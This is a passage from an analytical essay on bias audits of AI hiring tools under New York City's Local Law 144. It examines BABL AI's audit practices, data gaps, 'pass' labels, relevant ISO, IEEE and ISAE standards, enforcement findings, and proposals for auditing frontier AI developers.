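- advising the company on how to reduce the bias
- certifying that someone else's audit was done properly

Some saw no conflict between advising a client and auditing it. Two others thought that giving advice disqualified a firm from auditing, so they refused to call themselves auditors. They also said that the wider advisory work paid better than helping companies with an audit alone. If that is typical, a firm that stops advising in order to be independent loses its better-paid work.

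Sixteen interviews can't show how common each view is, and not every firm with published audits agreed to take part. Still, the argument for closeness has merit, because an audit of invented data is worthless however independent the auditor. That argument supports giving clients expert help before the audit, but a different firm can provide it. Hiring two firms costs more, which is a burden for a small vendor. If one firm does both jobs, a sensible rule is that it may help the client assemble honest data but not design the tests or controls it will later judge.

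### What the published audits contain

In 53% of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, and none by sex alone. When the researchers treated each breakdown as a separate set of results, 23% of the sets contained a low ratio. In 41% of those, a non-White group had a rate below four-fifths of the White rate, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

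Clients paid for these audits, and the resulting numbers were often unflattering, which is evidence against the cruder forms of the incentive argument. But the city sets the formula and doesn't punish anyone for a low ratio, so an auditor has little reason to hide one. Client pressure is more likely to affect decisions where the auditor has discretion, which are what data to accept and how to word the verdict.

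Most reports (75%) used historical data from real applicants, which several employers can legally pool. A reader often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Several audits by DCI Consulting had identical results under different employers' names, which the researchers call silent duplicates. The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from HireVue, a video-interview company, all seem to draw on the same analyses. DCI Consulting may have done nothing wrong, but someone applying to Burlington could be reading results based on people who applied to JetBlue. DCI Consulting also conducted most of the audits with impact ratios above 1, which are impossible if the most favoured group is the baseline. It described the aggregation method that produced them.

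Another 16% of reports used test data, and some of that data was very poor. For its audit of a company called Landed, Conductor AI generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. If the function drew every group's scores from the same range, the groups would score about equally no matter how the real tool treated them.

BABL AI has accepted weak test data as well. Brown's 2022 letter had asked the city to allow test data where real demographic data was lacking, and the city allowed it where there was too little historical data. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) covers software that takes webcam pictures during a job assessment and flags possible cheating, such as a missing face or a second face. HackerRank tested it on FairFace, a public collection of labelled face photographs. The software flagged essentially nobody, so every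 group had a selection rate and an impact ratio of 1.000.

Photographs chosen because they show a face are an easier test for software that looks for missing faces than a candidate in a dim room with a cheap webcam. The published rates cover only the missing-face check, whose result BABL AI considers equivalent to the result for the whole system. Another check looks for two different faces at different times in a session, and separate photographs probably reveal little about how often the software mistakes one candidate for two. BABL AI passed the system in every section, though it warned prominently that the amount and quality of the data were limited and called the dataset "minimally sufficient".

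BABL AI did something similar in June 2026. Eightfold's AI Interviewer questions candidates aloud, transcribes their answers and scores the transcript. Eightfold had too little real data on race, so it had a language model play the candidates and conveyed race only through their names. The impact ratios by race were all 0.963 or higher. This is a reasonable test of whether the scoring reacts to a name, but not of whether the system transcribes some accents worse than others. BABL AI again drew attention to the limitation, left its opinion unmodified and gave a pass.

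### How much missing data can hide

Even audits of real applicants leave many of them out. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several cases the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To find out how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest rates a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

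selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, the most favoured group has a selection rate of 0.6, and another 20 applicants are of unknown race. The reported impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83, which is above the four-fifths threshold. If all 20 belonged to the group and the tool rejected them, the group's rate would be 50 ÷ 120 and the ratio 0.69. If it selected all 20, the rate would be 70 ÷ 120 and the ratio 0.97. A reader can't tell from the audit alone where the true ratio falls in that range.

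Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

They also recommend an easy improvement: reporting how the tool treated the applicants of unknown race. If the tool selected 10 of the 20 in the example, the range narrows to between 0.76 and 0.91.

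The problem is much larger in the Eightfold audits. The 2023 report lacked a count of the missing applicants, yet BABL AI passed Eightfold on the criterion that called for one, perhaps because the dataset already excluded them. By 2026, Eightfold AI was reporting 15.4 million records with a known race and 85.6 million without, so the ratios by race describe about 15% of the total. The reported ratio for White applicants is 0.964, but the formula above would allow anything from about 0.06 to 1.46. Neither extreme is plausible, but the missing records could easily outweigh the small differences that the audit reports.

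### What a pass tells the reader

Gerchick and colleagues criticise an auditor for stating that tools had "passed" when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect. They do not name the auditor in the text, but their references show that the examples are BABL AI's 2023 and 2024 audits of Eightfold.

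The absence of published failures is weaker evidence of leniency than it seems. BABL AI screens clients before it audits them, and under the procedure in its 2024 HackerRank report, the auditor drafts a report *if the client passes*, so a failed audit would leave no public trace. For the same reason, BABL AI can't cite its published record as evidence of rigour. It could publish the number of clients it has turned away or failed, without naming them.

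BABL AI can answer the criticism about missing data by pointing to its caveats. A pass covers the client's testing and management, but it does not mean the system is free of bias. Someone who reads the whole report can work this out.

Most people won't read the whole report, and the label has become less helpful. In 2023 and 2024 the pass appeared beside "Disparate impact quantification", which at least suggests that BABL AI was judging the measurement. In the June 2026 report it appears beside "Disparate impact", which a job applicant would naturally take to mean that the tool has none.

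Lam and colleagues warn that superficial rigour leads to audit-washing, in which an audit distracts from the harms it was supposed to prevent, or even excuses them. They cite Goodman and Trehu's *Algorithmic Auditing* (2023), which also points out that an audit can be a condition of immunity from liability. In that case, a weak audit could leave an injured person without a legal claim.

A weak audit becomes audit-washing only when someone uses it to make the system look better than the evidence allows. The recruitment software company Sense came close when it announced that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues found neither the size of each group nor any count of missing data in the public version of that audit. The HackerRank audit is weak, but its report states the weaknesses near the top, so it is not audit-washing.

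Eightfold opens its web page by saying that an independent auditor examined the model for disparate impact and that "We passed." This is literally true, and the page discloses far more than most vendors do, including the full tables, the 85.6 million missing records and a statement that the audit does not certify the model as bias-free. But readers who stop at the opening will be misled, and BABL AI could prevent much of this by replacing "Disparate impact: PASS" with "Bias testing met the criteria".

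## What the ISO, IEEE and accounting standards require

BABL AI did not need any outside body's approval to use the words "Disparate impact: PASS". Engineers, accountants and standards bodies have all written rules that could limit that freedom, but the rules govern different things, so a company can meet one of these standards and none of the others.

| Standard | What it governs | Who checks compliance |
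|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certification body | An accreditation body |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A particular AI system | An assessor authorised by IEEE |
| IEEE 7003 | How developers deal with bias in a system | The developer, unless it hires someone |
| ISAE 3000 | An auditor's work and report | Professional bodies and regulators, for accountants; nobody in particular, for other firms |

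### Certifying the organisation

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run its work with AI. The guide *ISO/IEC 42001* from ANSI, the US standards institute, lists the system's main parts, including assessments of risk and of effects on people, rules for handling data, and security. The standard is meant for organisations of any size, whether they build AI or only use it.

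According to Intertek Inform, a company seeking certification first compares its practices with the standard, fills the gaps and audits itself. A certification body then reads the company's documents in a stage 1 audit and judges whether the company is ready. In stage 2 it checks whether people follow the system. A certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits during that time.

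A job applicant cannot tell from any of this whether a hiring tool is fair. ANSI states that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not certify products or services". Suppose a vendor finds that its tool has an impact ratio of 0.7 for Black applicants. It records the risk and assigns it to a manager, who decides, with written reasons, to keep selling the tool while engineers look for the cause. The vendor has followed its process, so it could keep its certificate. Another vendor with a fair tool could fail certification because it kept no records.

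The certificate is still worth having, because a company that never looks for bias is unlikely to find it. But BABL AI's audit is more useful to an applicant, because it covers some of the same topics and also includes the impact ratios.

### Supervising the certifiers

Accreditation bodies check that certifiers are competent and impartial, and since July 2025 they have been able to use ISO/IEC 42006 to do this. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

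The final draft of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires auditors to know about AI methods, the relevant law and the client's line of business. Their knowledge has to fit the technical area, so a team that can audit a company's image recognition may not be qualified to audit its language software. One person will rarely know enough, but the certifier can put together a team. The people who review the audit report and decide on the certificate also need relevant knowledge.

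The draft's impartiality rules are unusually specific. A certifier may not sell its certification clients advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may teach a public course but not one tailored to the client. It may check the client's readiness beforehand, but it may not recommend specific solutions or use the check to justify a shorter audit. It also may not do a client's internal audits, even if it calls them "assessments".

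Under these rules, BABL AI's staff could tell a prospective client that its risk assessment was incomplete, but not how to complete it.

Accreditation bodies have been putting the rules into practice. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is the form that India's accreditation board uses. The certifier lists its documents and fills in its part of the checklist, and the board's assessors complete the rest and make a recommendation. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported in November 2025 that BSI had become the first certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by the UK's national accreditation service, almost two years after the standard came out.

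BABL AI does not appear to hold any accreditation. In his April 2026 account of the firm's credentials, Brown mentions only its internal certification programme. Without accreditation, BABL AI can do mostly preparatory work under ISO/IEC 42001, such as comparing a client's practices with the standard or doing the internal audit. Clients who want an accredited certificate would have to go to another firm.

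### IEEE's standards for AI systems

The engineers' association IEEE runs CertifAIEd, a programme that assesses a particular AI product against criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. Assessors need IEEE's training and authorisation, so an organisation other than their employer has vouched for their competence.

IEEE 7003 is a standard on algorithmic bias for developers. It requires them to identify whom their system affects, check whether the data represents those people, record their decisions in a "bias profile", and keep watching for bias after release. Developers can follow the standard without hiring an assessor, and it sets no fixed impact ratio that a system must meet to pass.

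Neither seems to be used much in BABL AI's market. New York's law doesn't require either of them, and BABL AI's Harver report doesn't cite them. Brown's list of the frameworks BABL AI audits against includes Local Law 144, the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, but nothing from IEEE.

### What ISAE 3000 demands

The standard that BABL AI does invoke, ISAE 3000, comes from the accounting profession. It covers assurance on matters other than past financial statements, such as a sustainability report or the results of a bias test. It contains nothing specific to AI.

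The practitioner must first establish that the audit criteria are suitable, which under ISAE 3000 means relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners would apply them in much the same way.

One of BABL AI's 2023 criteria does badly on that test. In its audit of Eightfold, BABL AI required evidence that the test data was "within one year of the start date" of testing. TruEra's test in March 2023 used applications from 2021 and 2022, so more than half of the period fell outside the limit. BABL AI still passed Eightfold, perhaps because some of the data fell within the year, but another auditor could have failed Eightfold on the same dates. By the time of the Harver audit in July 2025, BABL AI had dropped the limit. The client instead had to state the period the data covered and justify why the data was representative, which is more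 flexible but leaves more to the auditor's judgement.

ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to state an opinion positively, for example that the results comply with the criteria in all material respects. Limited assurance takes less work, and the practitioner reports only that they found nothing to suggest a material problem. BABL AI aimed for reasonable assurance with Harver, as it had with Eightfold.

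ISAE 3000 also requires the firm to follow the accountants' international code of ethics and their quality management standard, or rules at least as demanding. The quality management standard covers matters such as supervision and the review of finished work. A practitioner from outside the accounting profession must name any alternative rules in the report. Practitioners may claim to comply with ISAE 3000 only if they have met all the relevant requirements.

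### BABL AI's change of standards

BABL AI's claims about ISAE 3000 have grown. In 2023 it said its report followed the standard's guidelines on assurance reports "where applicable". It took its evidence rules from the PCAOB and its independence rules from ForHumanity and Sarbanes–Oxley. It explained that there were no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms.

The Harver report, which pymetrics published with its explanatory sheet, has the same mixture in almost the same words. The main change is that BABL AI now calls its method a criterion audit instead of a "process audit". The report names rules on independence but no quality-management standard. That omission is consistent with following ISAE 3000 in part, but a report that claims full compliance should name such a standard.

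In April 2026, Brown wrote in an article that BABL AI's engagements "are conducted under ISAE 3000". He didn't mention ForHumanity, but BABL AI still cited ForHumanity's definition of independence two months later.

The change makes commercial sense because a corporate legal department has probably heard of ISAE 3000 but probably not of ForHumanity. Brown slightly oversells ISAE 3000 when he calls it the standard "used in financial auditing", since its full title excludes audits of historical financial information, but he describes it correctly later in the same article.

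But BABL AI now certifies its own auditors, which ForHumanity used to do from outside. In Brown's 2026 account, the company also writes the criteria and conducts the audits. He says the certification programme meets the standards that the Big Four and regulators expect, but he names no accounting firm or regulator that has reviewed it.

An accountant who claims to follow ISAE 3000 answers to a professional body, and often to a regulator, that can investigate and impose discipline. BABL AI answers to neither for this work. It may well meet every requirement, but its clients and the public have to take its word for it, even though audits are meant to spare people from relying on unchecked claims.

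### What the state found in New York

New York City could indirectly supervise auditors, because a bad bias audit can put an employer in breach of Local Law 144. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they apply to the employer, not the auditor.

The city reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. In a December 2025 audit, the State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. DCI Consulting reports that some concerned the bias auditor's independence or the quality of the data and methods. Others concerned how companies had posted their results.

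The city had a workbook for such reviews and could have consulted its own technology office, but used neither. It relied mainly on complaints and received few. Three quarters of the state's test calls to the city's 311 hotline were misdirected. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the technology office and review bias audits more carefully. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, and it did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state had found.

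Brown gave a more optimistic account in April 2026, writing that the city had signalled a more proactive approach, including using federal discrimination and consumer-protection filings as leads. DCI Consulting's summary of the city's reply does not support that, although the city has since added staff and may have changed its approach. Brown and DCI Consulting both sell audits under this law, so they benefit if employers expect it to be enforced.

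Few other rules put BABL AI's auditors under supervision. Brown acknowledges that neither Colorado's AI law nor California's hiring rules require an independent audit, and that the EU's AI Act allows companies to assess their own hiring tools.

### Audits of frontier developers

Proposals for stronger supervision have come mainly from people worried about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from AI companies. They propose standard contract terms to make opinion shopping harder.

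Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest level, they could rule out material deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. BABL AI's attestation engagements resemble the lower levels, because the firm admits that clients can deceive it undetected. Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors to define the metrics themselves instead of approving a company's choice, which is closer to BABL AI's direct engagements.

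Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, offer another way to grade an audit:

grade = min(P, S, E)

P measures the auditor's independence from the audited company, S measures how few components the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system, and E measures how hard the evidence would be to fake. Each is scored from 0 to 3, and the lowest score sets the grade. An outside firm paid by the company it audits gets a 2 for P, but logs that the company controls get only a 1 for E. The scheme is for AI agents, and Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a conventional audit sufficient for a classifier that scores job applications but leaves the decision to a human. The reasoning still applies to BABL AI, since stricter independence rules would do little for an audit that relies on records the client could have altered.

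Developers usually give outside evaluators access under private contracts. AEF-1, a narrower voluntary standard from a group of AI evaluators, sets rules for disclosing the terms of those contracts so that readers can judge how free the evaluators were.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, applies its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 they must commission an independent audit every year. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in New York, the penalties apply to the audited company.

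The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version engrossed before it became law, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, and its report must name the staff involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer publishes the report with redactions. The audit provisions do not require accreditation.

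Much of this would suit BABL AI. The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with written requirements, including the developer's own safety framework, and examines its internal controls. That is close to a criterion audit and has the same limitation, because the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. BABL AI's fixed fees would also meet the rule on payment.

The competence requirement is harder to meet. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and BABL AI's published audits are of hiring tools. BABL AI could hire such experts before 2028. It would also have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which did not exist for algorithms in July 2025, according to its Harver report.

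So BABL AI could probably meet the formal requirements, but it is small enough that one frontier developer could become a client it can't afford to lose. The engrossed bill does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer. It would be more realistic for BABL AI to join a consortium, which Brundage and colleagues suggest for auditors who lack some of the necessary expertise. BABL AI could examine governance and documents while a specialist tests the models.
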